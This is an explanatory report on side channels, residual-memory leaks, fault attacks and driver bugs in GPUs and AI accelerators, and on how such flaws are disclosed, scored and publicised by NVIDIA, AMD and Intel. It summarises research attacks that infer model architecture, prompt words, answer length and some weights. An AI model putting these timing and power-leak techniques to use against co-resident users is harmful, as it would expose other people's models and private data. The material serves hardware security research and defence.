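# Disclosing and scoring side-channel vulnerabilities in AI accelerators and their drivers

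## What are side channels in AI accelerators and drivers?

A side channel is a measurable by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes or the power it draws, that reveals secret data to someone who cannot read the data directly. MITRE's *CWE-203*, a reference entry on this type of weakness, gives the example of a password check that compares one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with the right first character takes slightly longer to fail than one with the wrong first character, so an attacker who can measure such small differences can work out the password one character at a time.

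AI accelerators, the chips that specialise in the parallel arithmetic AI models need, have side channels too. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys attacks on GPUs, reprogrammable chips and custom accelerators. The attackers in these studies want the model's architecture, its weights (the numbers that training produced) or the user's inputs. Some attacks need a probe close to the chip to measure its power draw or radio emissions. Others need only co-residency, meaning the attacker's program runs on the same machine or chip as the victim's. Data centres make co-residency easy because unrelated customers rent parts of the same hardware.

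### What the GPU and its driver do

Running a trained model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, called weights, by other tables that represent the user's text or image. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to reported flaws, an application first copies data from the computer's main memory to the GPU. A GPU kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU and is unrelated to the operating system's kernel, then does the arithmetic, and the central processor (CPU) copies the results back. A language model repeats the arithmetic for every token, or word fragment, of its answer, so longer answers keep the chip busy for longer.

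Applications use the accelerator through its driver, the software that controls the chip for them and for the operating system. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that on NVIDIA's chips, the privileged part of the driver reserves GPU memory, submits commands, moves data in and out, and switches the chip from one program to the next.

The driver also separates the memory of running programs, called processes. Each process has its own virtual addresses, and the driver maintains page tables that map them to physical memory. A hardware unit on the GPU uses these tables to translate addresses, so in normal operation a process has no address that leads to another process's data.

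### Where weights, prompts and answers sit

Model data passes through several memories on its way to an answer, and what an attacker can learn depends on which one is exposed.

- Global memory is the GPU's large main store. It holds the weights, along with the key-value cache, a record of intermediate results that lets a language model continue a text without recomputing all of it.
- Local memory is small and fast. CERT/CC compares it to a cache that software manages, and puts its size between tens of kilobytes and several megabytes. Since a model's tables are far bigger than that, software libraries cut them into tiles and load a few at a time. At any moment local memory may hold pieces of weights, inputs or outputs, as the security firm Trail of Bits explained in *LeftoverLocals* (2024).
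- Registers are smaller still and hold the values that the GPU is working on at that instant.
- Host memory is the computer's ordinary main memory, outside the GPU. Prompts arrive there first.

Prompts can remain in host memory even when a GPU does part of the work. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put marked strings into prompts for Qwen3.5-9B, which ran partly on a GPU, and searched host memory straight after a request. They recovered nine of the strings. After two more requests to the same server process, they recovered all sixteen planted by then. The strings disappeared from the examined regions only when the server process ended.

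With unified virtual memory, the driver moves pages (fixed-size blocks of memory) between the host and the GPU, depending on which processor is using them. When GPU memory fills up, the driver sends the least recently used pages back to the host. Programmers like this because a model can then be larger than the GPU's memory, but another program sharing the hardware may be able to time these transfers.

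### How strangers come to share a chip

The simplest arrangement gives one customer a whole GPU, but much of the chip may then sit idle. Microsoft's Azure documentation describes three ways to share a GPU. Time-slicing lets programs take turns. Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs GPU kernels from several programs at the same time. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides certain NVIDIA chips into hardware partitions, each with its own compute cores, memory and cache. Microsoft recommends MIG for production work and describes the isolation under MPS as minimal.

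Time-slicing offers "no memory or fault-isolation", according to NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025). This probably means that programs share one pool of memory with no hardware partitions between them, and that a fault in one can disturb the others. It probably doesn't mean that any program can read another's data, because Lin and colleagues describe separate page tables for each process, including on time-sliced GPUs.

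The separation between users also depends on the software around the GPU. Containers, which bundle an application with the files it needs, share the host's single GPU driver. Virtual machines can provide more separation because NVIDIA's vGPU product gives each user a guest driver, as Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh explain in *PAGE404* (2026). They add that vGPU does not support machines with Arm processors, where the strongest separation available is a MIG partition inside a container.

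Customers who each have their own GPU may still share the server's host memory. Co-residency also occurs outside the cloud, since two apps on a phone or laptop normally use the same GPU.

### Four kinds of flaw

A side channel lets an attacker infer data without reading it directly. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates one between two GPUs in the same server. The attacker's program on one GPU repeatedly reads its own buffer in host memory and times the reads. A language model on the other GPU writes to host memory while it generates an answer. These reads and writes pass through the same memory controller, so the attacker's reads are slower while the model generates. The attacker estimates the answer's length from how long the slowdown lasts. The estimates placed answers almost exactly in order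 of length, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

Song and colleagues infer that the slowdown comes from address lookups, because the hardware must consult tables in host memory to find each new page. At a constant data rate, the attacker's reads slowed when the victim spread its writes over many memory pages, but hardly changed when the victim reused a few. The signal vanished when they switched the translation hardware off and returned when they switched it back on. The full attack worked on about two thirds of fresh victim processes, but the signal from a production serving system that sent its data in bursts was too weak to exploit.

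In a residual-memory leak, one program finishes, its memory isn't cleared, and the next program reads what remains. The attacker reads the data directly and doesn't have to infer it. AMD's February 2025 security bulletin, *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, describes a case in the company's Linux drivers. The drivers did not sufficiently clear global memory, so a malicious process could read data left by another process on the same GPU.

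Fault attacks disturb the hardware until stored data changes. In the best-known one, Rowhammer, a program accesses a row of memory cells so rapidly that bits flip in the row beside it. Lin and colleagues used these bit flips on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 to alter the GPU's page tables, which let an ordinary program read and write other processes' GPU memory.

The last kind is an ordinary programming mistake in the driver. In a use-after-free, for instance, the code releases a block of memory but keeps using its address, where an attacker may have placed other data. Enginsight's database entry *CVE-2026-24187* describes a use-after-free in NVIDIA's Linux display driver. An attacker who exploits it might crash the system, gain privileges, read or change data, or run code.

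The four kinds have different causes, but their effects overlap. For example, NIST's *CVE-2026-24198* covers a driver bug that lets an attacker obtain sensitive memory by winning a race between two operations, with no side channel involved. A single attack can also combine several kinds. Lin and colleagues' fault attack required knowing when the driver was creating new page tables, which they learned through a side channel by timing their own memory requests.

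### Why the difference matters for repairs

Press coverage and vendor bulletins often use the word "leak" for both side channels and residual-memory leaks. AMD titled its bulletin on LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read what another had left in local memory, *GPU Memory Leaks*. Programmers use "memory leak" to mean memory that a program never releases. Researchers also mix the categories. Mohammadi and colleagues group leftover register contents and timing effects under one heading about leakage when a GPU switches between programs.

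The straightforward remedy for leftover data is to overwrite it. MITRE's entry for this weakness, *CWE-226*, rates overwriting as highly effective but says operating systems usually skip it because clearing memory takes time and resources. AMD points to a repaired driver in version 6.10 of the Linux kernel as the fix for its uncleared global memory. Registers were harder to fix, and AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes a new operating mode that clears them between processes but stops processes from running in parallel. The mode is off by default, so users who want the protection must turn it on.

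A timing side channel leaves no data to wipe, and its signal often comes from a feature meant to make the chip fast. Nazaraliyev and colleagues studied a clear case on NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU in one module. The hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of host memory. When the count reaches a threshold, 256 accesses by default, the driver moves the busy page into GPU memory, where later reads are faster. All MIG partitions share the counters and the driver code that responds to them, so a neighbour's activity delays the attacker's own page moves. These delays were enough to tell language models apart and to estimate the length of a prompt. *GPU.zip*, another channel of this type, exploits the data compression built into nearly all modern GPUs.

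A vendor could remove such a feature but would lose the speed it provides. Other defences exist, and "inherent" can be too strong a word. Song and colleagues made their own attack no better than guessing in two ways, by placing the customers on separate memory controllers and by evening out the victim's pattern of memory use. The server's operator has to apply the first defence, because it depends on where each job runs and a driver update can't add a second memory controller.

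Ordinary bugs are in principle the easiest to repair, because developers can correct the code. The security firm Quarkslab analysed two Linux driver bugs, and NVIDIA fixed one of them by adding a check to a single function.

### Identifiers, weakness types and scores

Large vendors have a product security incident response team (PSIRT) that handles reports of flaws in their products. A formally recognized flaw receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which consists of a year and a serial number. For example, CVE-2024-36353 identifies AMD's uncleared global memory flaw. The identifier ensures that everyone discussing a flaw means the same one.

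The CVE catalogue dates from 1999. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsors it and the nonprofit MITRE runs it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026). Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities may assign identifiers. There were 24 of them in 2016 and more than 400 by about the program's 25th anniversary. AMD and NVIDIA are both numbering authorities for their own products, so they have a large say in whether a fault in one of their chips gets an identifier.

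MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of mistake. Many CVE identifiers can point to the same CWE entry. Side channels belong under CWE-203, "Observable Discrepancy", which covers products whose behaviour differs in ways that an outsider can observe and learn from. CWE-208 is a narrower entry for timing differences. Residual-memory leaks belong under CWE-226, which covers sensitive information that a product does not remove from a resource before the resource is reused. CWE-226 is on MITRE's 2025 list of the most important hardware weaknesses.

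In practice, these labels are applied less consistently. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-36353* (2025) shows that AMD's PSIRT assigned its global-memory flaw to CWE-459, "Incomplete Cleanup", a broader parent of CWE-226 and a reasonable choice. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2023-4969* incorrectly puts LeftoverLocals under CWE-401, which covers a different mistake, a program's failure to release memory. Searching by these labels will therefore give an inaccurate count of GPU side channels.

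The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, using a fixed set of judgements such as what access an attacker needs and how much harm results. Versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use and can give different scores. For example, AMD (2025) scored one graphics flaw 8.8 under version 3.1 and 8.5 under version 4.0.

A vulnerability's score depends partly on how serious the loss of confidential data is, which is easier to judge for some types of flaw than others. AMD rated this loss as high for its uncleared global memory flaw, which scored 6.5. That rating is easy to defend because an attacker can read the victim's actual data from memory. A timing channel reveals only a series of delays, so the scorer must first decide how serious it is that an attacker can work out which model a customer runs or how long its answers are.

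## How much model or training data have these attacks recovered?

Side-channel attacks have revealed a lot about which model a chip is running, but have recovered little of the model itself. Unprivileged programs have identified the running model from a list, worked out how many layers it has and estimated the length of its answers. Recovering words from prompts and answers takes more preparation, and researchers have mostly done it on small models, with a word list prepared in advance. They have also guessed fairly well whether a particular record was in the training data, but only for a model that can stop early. Weights are even harder to recover, and the clearest results come from a tiny network and an attacker with a probe at the chip. No published side-channel attack on an accelerator, including those from 2026, appears to have recovered a training record word for word.

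In most of these papers' experiments, the researchers first record the signal while running models or processing words they know, then train a classifier on the recordings and test it on new ones. An accuracy of 97% means the classifier chose the right item from a fixed list 97% of the time. It couldn't identify a model that wasn't on the list. Accuracy also depends on the length of the list, because choosing between two items is much easier than choosing among eighteen.

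### Model architecture

A model's architecture includes the type, number and size of its layers. Attackers have been able to infer parts of it since at least 2018, when researchers at the University of California, Riverside published *Rendered Insecure*. According to bit-tech (2018), they used a spy program on an NVIDIA GPU to infer a neural network's internal structure. Other attacks in the paper identified the websites a user visited and timed keystrokes in a password box, and these could also work on AMD's chips. Some of the signals came from performance counters, which programmers use to see how heavily their code loads the chip.

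NVIDIA has since released a driver patch that can restrict access to the counters, but timing still leaks information. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied NVLink, the fast connection over which NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data. The attacker and the victim used different GPUs on the same link, and the attacker timed its own transfers. Even a four-byte transfer by another program could slow them by more than 10%.

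The researchers tried to tell apart 18 applications, including eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks that ranged from simple regression to the image classifier ResNet-50. They measured success with the F1 score, which falls both when their classifier misses an application and when it names one wrongly. On V100 GPUs rented from Google, timing alone gave a score of 96.8% when the victim used two GPUs and 73.4% when it used eight. Reading the performance counters as well raised the scores to 97.8% and 85.4%.

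Zhang and colleagues identified the application but left recovering the settings of its layers to future work. The networks were training on small images of handwritten digits, and none was a large language model. The 97.8% figure doesn't apply to customers in separate virtual machines. An attacker there cannot compete for the link and has to rely on the counters, which are still accessible on clouds that let customers choose their own driver version. The team found a leak between virtual machines on Google's cloud, but they used it to identify 3D characters that the victim was rendering, with F1 scores above 88%.

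Restricting the counters also does not restrict access to the chip's power and temperature sensors. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used readings from NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool, which needs no administrator rights. The sensors measure the whole physical chip, so dividing it into MIG partitions does not give each customer a separate reading. The attacker in the paper's threat model is in another virtual machine on the same GPU.

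The targets were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In a translation model, one half of the network processes the sentence and the other half generates the translation word by word. The second half processes a longer sequence for each new word, so power use climbs in steps. Models with more layers drew more power and produced more steps. The power draw of a conventional image network on the same GPU held steady at about 27.5 watts.

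For the main tests, Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded power and temperature on an A40, a data-centre GPU, about seven times a second for two minutes. They used eight public language models from four families. The classifier identified the right family 89% of the time on average and 95% at best. For eight vision models, the average was about 85%. The average for language models stayed at about 89% when other programs ran on the GPU at the same time, as is normal in a data centre.

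The paper describes these findings as extracting a transformer's "parameters", by which it means the number of layers and the number of attention heads, the parallel units with which a transformer relates words to one another. The word usually means weights, and the researchers recovered none of those. Accuracy for the layer and head counts was often 100%, but there were few options to choose from. One test chose among four sizes of the T5 model, and another between two sizes of a Meta model. The researchers also let the GPU cool to the same temperature before each recording, though they argue that a real attacker wouldn't need to because a server runs the same work continuously.

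Chaudhuri and colleagues tested what an attacker could gain from an architecture alone. They built a substitute for a translation model, and its output scored about 93.5 on BERTScore, a measure of how closely it matched the original's in meaning. This is weaker evidence of theft than it looks, because two competent translation models should produce similar text even if neither copied the other. Their test on two Google vision models is more worrying. They altered images to fool their own substitutes, and the same images fooled the originals between 83% and 99% of the time. However, they give no comparison with substitutes of the wrong architecture, so it is unclear how much of this success came from the leak.

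NVIDIA did not dispute the finding. It told the researchers that customers should disable this telemetry for more sensitive uses, such as confidential computing and MIG, and that it was evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. It also approved publication and offered to credit the researchers on its product security page.

MIG's separation may have gaps besides power sensors. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, describes a side-channel attack on how MIG divides the GPU's cache.

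### Why weights are harder to steal

An architecture contains very little information. Telling 18 applications apart takes about four bits, whereas a model with a billion 16-bit weights contains 16 billion bits. The architecture also affects every run of the model in the same way, so an attacker can watch many runs and average out the noise. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that the most popular transformers share a small set of layer and head counts, which leaves few plausible answers.

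None of this helps much with recovering weights. Mohammadi and colleagues compare weights with cryptographic keys, the traditional target of side-channel attacks. A key is short and has a fixed length, while a neural network can have billions of weights, and how they leak varies with the layer and the input.

In *Kraken*, the most detailed work on weights, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) measured the radio emissions of NVIDIA GPUs. They placed a probe on the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and cameras, while it ran a two-layer image network. They recovered all 288 weights of the first layer. This took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings on average, while BarraCUDA, an earlier attack of the same type, needed millions. Unlike BarraCUDA, the attack also targeted the Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the computation in modern AI models.

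The improvement came from a better estimate of the chip's energy use. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and earlier researchers had modelled one thread and treated the others as noise. Horvath and colleagues included in their estimate all the threads that multiply the same weight by different inputs, so the attacker could use more of the signal.

This attack also depended on control over the inputs. The GPU stores sums of several products, for example

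*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈,

where each *w* is a secret weight and each *x* a known input. If all eight weights have 16 bits, an attacker who must guess them together faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities, which is hopeless. On the small image network, the researchers set the other inputs to zero so that each sum depended on a single 8-bit weight. That left 256 possibilities.

This trick doesn't work on a language model because the model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, which the attacker can't set to zero. Horvath and colleagues calculate that holding the rest of the sum constant would reduce the search to at most 2⁴⁴ possibilities per weight, but they accept that even this may not be practical on a language model.

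The researchers used an antenna to pick up emissions from an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer GPU, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The antenna worked from up to a metre away, through glass. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to find the eighth among 5,106 candidates. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one of the three weight tables they tested, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They describe the attack as a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

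With the same antenna, an attacker a metre away could fairly easily count the tokens the model generated, but could barely narrow down the value of a single weight.

Small fine-tuned add-ons are the exception that may matter most in practice. Many developers adapt a free public model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. For a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million weights, LoRA learns a change as the product of two narrow tables. If these are eight numbers wide, they contain 2 × 2,048 × 8 = 32,768 weights, less than 1% of the original. Adapting one such table in each of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers would add about 524,000 weights.

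Horvath and colleagues consider LoRA weights the realistic target because an attacker who recognises the public model can download all the other weights. But half a million LoRA weights is far more than the 288 weights they recovered, and their method relied on inputs that a language model would not accept.

Other attacks have recovered whole networks. Mohammadi and colleagues credit an attack called NNLeak with extracting full models from AI accelerators by analysing power use, but they leave threats to transformers for future research. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites two attacks that obtain the data directly. In Hermes, an attacker with physical access to the connection between the CPU and GPU copied the traffic and rebuilt a model without loss. TunnelS used modified drivers to copy the GPU's memory while the model kept running. Serving software stores weights in large unbroken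 blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so the raw bytes are enough to reconstruct the model. Theft of a complete model is therefore a real danger, but the attacks that come closest to it at scale read the weights instead of inferring them.

### Prompts and answers

The general features of a user's conversation are the easiest to learn. Working from another GPU in the same server, Song and colleagues used delays to estimate the length of an answer and infer whether the model had refused a request, but they recovered none of the text. A refusal can be revealing if the attacker knows roughly what the user was doing, but this leak is generally modest.

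Attacks on AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, may reveal more about behaviour. *PolicySniff* (2026) describes how an attacker on the same GPU can infer an agent's policy state. The attacker must have profiled the exact task beforehand and must probe the GPU invasively.

Actual words have leaked on Apple's M1, where the CPU and GPU share a cache. In *SLAC*, Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary background program alongside a language model on the chip's GPU. To process a token, the model looks up that token's row in a large table. Reading the row pushes some of the background program's data out of the shared cache, and the program can tell which data is missing because it takes longer to read back. Different tokens affect different parts of the cache, so the missing data helps reveal which token the model processed.

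Xu and colleagues first tried to identify the sensitive word in a prompt. They tested two small models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion weights and GPT-2 Medium with 350 million. Each prompt named either one of 1,000 diseases or one of 100 stock tickers, and the attacker had the full list. A program using only the CPU found the right word 76% to 81% of the time. If the attacker could use the GPU too, accuracy rose to 91% to 95%.

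The attacker also recovered the model's answers, with up to 88.9% accuracy. This accuracy depends heavily on the predictability of language. The attacker profiled the 3,000 most common tokens but could distinguish only 128 regions of the cache for TinyLlama, so each observation left about 23 candidates. The attacker then ran a copy of the same model and chose the candidate with the highest predicted probability. This method should work well for ordinary sentences, but probably much less well for passwords or unusual names, which users may most want to protect.

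A physical attack has done better on words outside the attacker's list, although it targeted an ordinary CPU. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B. They identified which of 50 medical and privacy-related keywords the model had generated with 97.2% accuracy. For words they had not profiled, the correct token ranked in the top 100 of the model's 128,000 tokens in 67% of cases. They also reconstructed the meaning of prompts, but not their exact wording.

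The researchers tested the attack under favourable conditions. They fixed the processor's speed, and for the 50-keyword test they used a single prompt template that produced two-token replies. GPUs do far more work in parallel, which adds noise, so the attack may be less accurate on an accelerator.

Attackers don't need this guesswork when they exploit residual-memory leaks such as LeftoverLocals. An old driver that doesn't clear memory may put users' prompts at greater risk than more ingenious timing attacks do.

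### Training data

Most claims about training data concern membership inference, in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, learning that someone's record was in the training set would reveal that the person had cancer. Membership inference could also help a copyright holder show that a company had used its work.

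The leading hardware example is *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025), which studied AMX, an accelerator for matrix arithmetic that Intel builds into the cores of its recent server CPUs. To save electricity, the chip powers AMX down in stages when it is idle. An AMX instruction takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully powered and up to 20,000 when it has to power up from the deepest stage. A program on the same core can therefore tell whether another program has used AMX recently by timing its own AMX instruction.

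An attacker can often infer whether an example was in the training data of an "early exit" model, which saves time by stopping partway when it is confident. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data, so those examples exit early more often and leave AMX idle for longer. Kalyanapu and colleagues built a 24-layer transformer that could stop after layer 12. Their attack was correct 81% of the time, without seeing the model's output or confidence. It identified 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others.

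These error rates would be a serious problem for an attacker with a long list of candidates. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate records were in the training set. The attack would flag 78 of them, along with 1,584 that weren't, so fewer than one in twenty flagged records would have been in the training set. The attack would work better for someone who already had good reason to suspect that a particular record was used.

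The attack also fails on a model that always runs every layer, because such a model gives no early-exit signal. Kalyanapu and colleagues found a similar limit in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to one of several sub-networks. They identified the chosen sub-network every time when two sub-networks differed by at least eight layers, but did no better than chance when the difference was two layers. They list more than a dozen places in popular AI software where AMX use might reveal private information, but they ran the membership test on a model they had built themselves.

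Intel confirmed the findings after a disclosure process that ran from May 2023 to May 2024. In June 2024 Lenovo released a firmware update, marked critical, that blocks the most serious variants. The researchers say a complete fix probably needs new hardware. Keeping AMX powered on at all times would remove the signal, but it increased power consumption by 12% in their tests.

Membership inference reveals only whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. A second experiment by Xu and colleagues, on the Apple M1, came closest to recovering unknown data. It targeted graph neural networks, which make predictions about items using the connections between them, such as friendships in a social network. When the model answers a query about an item, it fetches data on that item's neighbours, and the attacker can tell from the cache which neighbours it fetched. By querying every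 item many times, the attacker can rebuild the network of connections.

On Pubmed, a benchmark with 19,717 items, the CPU-only attack recovered 97.9% of the connections, and 99.8% of the connections it reported were correct. It was less precise on denser networks, but it found more than 90% of the connections on all five datasets. The attack therefore exposes most of the private connections between items, but not what the model stores about each item. It observes the graph the model uses when it answers, which may not be the one its developers trained it on.

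An attacker could try to recover verbatim training records indirectly, by stealing a model's weights and then extracting the records from them. Mohammadi and colleagues note that models can retain parts of their training data, especially after fine-tuning on a small, sensitive dataset. LoRA add-ons are a particular concern because developers often train them on such data and they are the smallest set of weights to steal. Nobody appears to have carried out both steps on an accelerator, from a side channel to a readable training record.

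## How does a report travel from the researcher to the public?

A researcher who finds a flaw in an accelerator or its driver usually tells the vendor privately and waits. The vendor confirms the flaw, scores it, prepares a fix, passes the fix to the companies that build or run the hardware, and publishes a bulletin. This process is called coordinated disclosure. During the waiting period, called an embargo, everyone who knows about the flaw agrees to keep it secret. The vendor makes most of the decisions. The researcher's main leverage is the freedom to publish, and the large chip makers ask researchers to give up much of that freedom.

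Two voluntary international standards describe the process. ISO/IEC 29147 covers a vendor's dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work, from checking a report to releasing a fix. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) covers the same stages and gives more space to problems, such as a vendor that never answers.

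### From private report to bulletin

Researchers have to do much of the vendor's work when they write the report. NVIDIA asks for the product and version, a working demonstration on the latest public release, the CWE weakness type, and a proposed CVSS score with reasons. The form on Intel's *reporting vulnerability* page also has a line for any plans to disclose the flaw, so Intel can see how long it has before the flaw may become public.

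NVIDIA bars researchers in its disclosure programme from trying to access other people's data and from testing systems that it neither owns nor has authorised. To show a leak between two cloud customers, a researcher therefore has to act as both customers. The cloud provider may have its own rules about such tests, and NVIDIA can't waive them.

A first reply usually comes quickly. Over 90 days in spring 2026, NVIDIA took an average of under five days to send a first response, under a week to triage a report (check that it was complete and plausible), and more than three weeks to reach a decision.

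Side-channel flaws are harder to reproduce than most bugs because a timing attack produces statistics rather than a clear failure such as a crash. Those statistics depend on the chip, the driver version and whatever else the machine is running. An engineer who tried Song and colleagues' cross-GPU attack only once would have had about a one in three chance of seeing nothing.

The vendor then decides the severity. Under the terms of Intel's former bounty programme, engineers and security specialists determined whether the flaw was real and affected an eligible product, and the product security incident response team (PSIRT) worked out the severity with them. Researchers can propose a score, but AMD reserves the right to determine it.

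Some reports do not lead to a CVE identifier. Two academics in South Korea used AMD's bounty programme to report a timing side channel in its Zen processors. In April 2026, AMD (2026) published a notice that thanked them and referred programmers to its existing guidance on Spectre, an older family of processor attacks. AMD had concluded that the researchers' method could help an attacker exploit weaknesses AMD already knew about. The notice has no CVE identifier or score, so anyone who tracks flaws by identifier would miss it.

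None of the three companies promises a fix by a set date. NVIDIA says its timing depends on the severity, the product, the development and testing cycles, and whether the fix has to wait for a major release. NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that it will address every issue.

Owners can usually install a driver fix themselves, but a firmware fix normally comes from the company that built the device. In a February bulletin on its Athlon and Ryzen processors, AMD (2026) listed the dates it had sent fixes to device makers and told users to ask those makers for the update. Device makers can also report flaws to NVIDIA separately, through their account manager.

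Cloud operators benefit from early notice because they may have to move customers' jobs and restart thousands of machines to install a driver. NVIDIA says it may notify customers through "targeted communications" or a public bulletin, but it doesn't explain who receives the targeted communications. A large cloud company may well hear about a vulnerability before a university with a single rack of GPUs.

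The embargo normally ends when NVIDIA publishes the bulletin. NVIDIA does this once a fix or workaround exists, or once it has planned to announce one later. It doesn't publish exploit code or discuss details beyond those in the bulletin and related documents. If a flaw attracts attention early, or attackers seem likely to use it, NVIDIA may issue a "Security Notice" sooner, which may lack a complete set of patches.

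### How NVIDIA's score decides the publicity

NVIDIA also uses the score to decide how prominently to announce a flaw. Its policy page, last updated in February 2022, sets out the following plan.

| CVSS base score | Rating | Where NVIDIA announces the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0–10.0 | Critical | Security bulletin |
| 7.0–8.9 | High | Security bulletin |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | Security bulletin |
| 3.9 or below | Low | Product release note |

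Customers can subscribe to the bulletins by email. A release note accompanies a particular version of a product, and an administrator might read it only when installing that version.

For side channels, the scorer's judgement of how serious a leak is can decide whether NVIDIA's plan calls for a bulletin. Suppose an attacker with an ordinary account on the machine can read some confidential information but can't change data or crash anything. If the scorer rates the loss of confidentiality as low, the CVSS 3.1 base score can't exceed 3.8, which is below the cut-off, however easy the attack is. If the scorer rates it as high and the attack needs no action by the victim, the score is at least 4.7, which is above the cut-off.

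NVIDIA can depart from the plan when "additional factors are not properly captured in the CVSS score", but it doesn't list those factors. It could publish a bulletin about a low-scoring leak of model weights or withhold one about a higher-scoring flaw. The plan applies to "non-third-party software vulnerabilities", which could mean only flaws in NVIDIA's own software or every flaw outside other companies' software, including flaws in NVIDIA's chips.

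NVIDIA advises customers to calculate an environmental score, which adjusts the base score for their own systems and the value of their data. This is sensible because NVIDIA bases its own assessment on an average across many installations. But a business whose main asset is a private model would most want to raise the score of leaks rated minor, and the plan puts those leaks where that business is least likely to see them.

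NVIDIA's recent bulletins fit the plan. On 30 September 2026, NVIDIA disclosed 114 flaws in its display driver and vGPU software, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). It rated 63 of the 98 display driver flaws High and the other 35 Medium. Because minor flaws go in release notes under the plan, the lack of Low ratings doesn't show that the driver has none, and estimates of the typical severity of GPU flaws based on these bulletins will be too high.

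AMD doesn't apply the same cut-off. Its February bulletin includes a flaw in the AMD Secure Processor, a separate security processor, that could let an attacker infer the contents of kernel memory. The flaw scored only 1.8 under CVSS 4.0.

### Who may publish, and when

NVIDIA gives researchers two different rules on publication. On its policy page, the company says they are welcome to discuss a flaw publicly once it has released an update or mitigation information. Its disclosure programme on Intigriti, a platform that handles reports for many companies, bars them from sharing findings without prior written permission. The terms make no exception for flaws NVIDIA has already fixed.

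The two rules can coexist because the Intigriti terms apply to people who take part in that programme. A researcher who emails the PSIRT directly, which NVIDIA still allows, may not have accepted them. But NVIDIA encourages researchers to use the programme on the page where it credits them, so many will probably agree to the stricter rule without comparing it with the policy page. Email has a condition too, as the policy page says that information in a report becomes "the sole information of NVIDIA". It's unclear what this would mean for a researcher's own paper.

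NVIDIA sometimes gives permission to publish, as it did for Chaudhuri and colleagues' work on power readings. But a researcher with a conference deadline can't count on getting permission in time, and NVIDIA doesn't commit to answering requests within a fixed period.

AMD's bounty terms in April 2026 required researchers to get written consent before discussing a flaw, even if AMD had ruled the report out of scope or ineligible for payment. SC Media's *AMD faces backlash over alleged bug bounty denial and changed disclosure rules* connects this clause to a dispute over AMD's automatic updater. A researcher named Paul said he had found that an attacker who intercepted the updater's traffic could run code on the victim's machine. By his account, AMD kept him under embargo for 124 days, longer than the customary 90, and rebuilt the download code, then refused to pay a $10,000 bounty because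 attacks that intercept traffic were out of scope. AMD allegedly extended the secrecy rule to out-of-scope reports after he criticised the company in public.

The account comes largely from the researcher, but the clause is in AMD's terms and has the same effect whoever was right about the updater. AMD has a reasonable case for secrecy while it prepares a fix, because a flaw that earns no bounty can still harm users. The case is much weaker if AMD has no plan to fix the flaw, because the researcher would then have to keep quiet indefinitely about a risk that users could perhaps reduce themselves. This problem affects side channels in particular, since vendors often exclude them from the attacks a product is meant to withstand.

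Intel's former bounty terms required researchers to get written consent before disclosing a flaw publicly. Apple's bounty rules have required them to wait for its security advisory. Apple doesn't confirm or discuss a flaw until it has investigated and released a fix.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, sets vendors a deadline of 90 days to release a fix. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the update. Since July 2025, it has also announced the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw to the vendor. A fixed deadline puts pressure on slow vendors, but it isn't adjusted for how long a repair takes, which can be a long time if the repair involves firmware or a new chip.

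### What vendors pay

NVIDIA's policy page still says the company has no bounty programme, but *Intigriti teams with NVIDIA to launch bug bounty and vulnerability disclosure program* (Barlow, 2025) announced one in July 2025. NVIDIA now runs a public programme that pays between $150 and $15,000. The policy page still lists CVSS 3.1 as the version NVIDIA uses, while AMD has adopted version 4.0.

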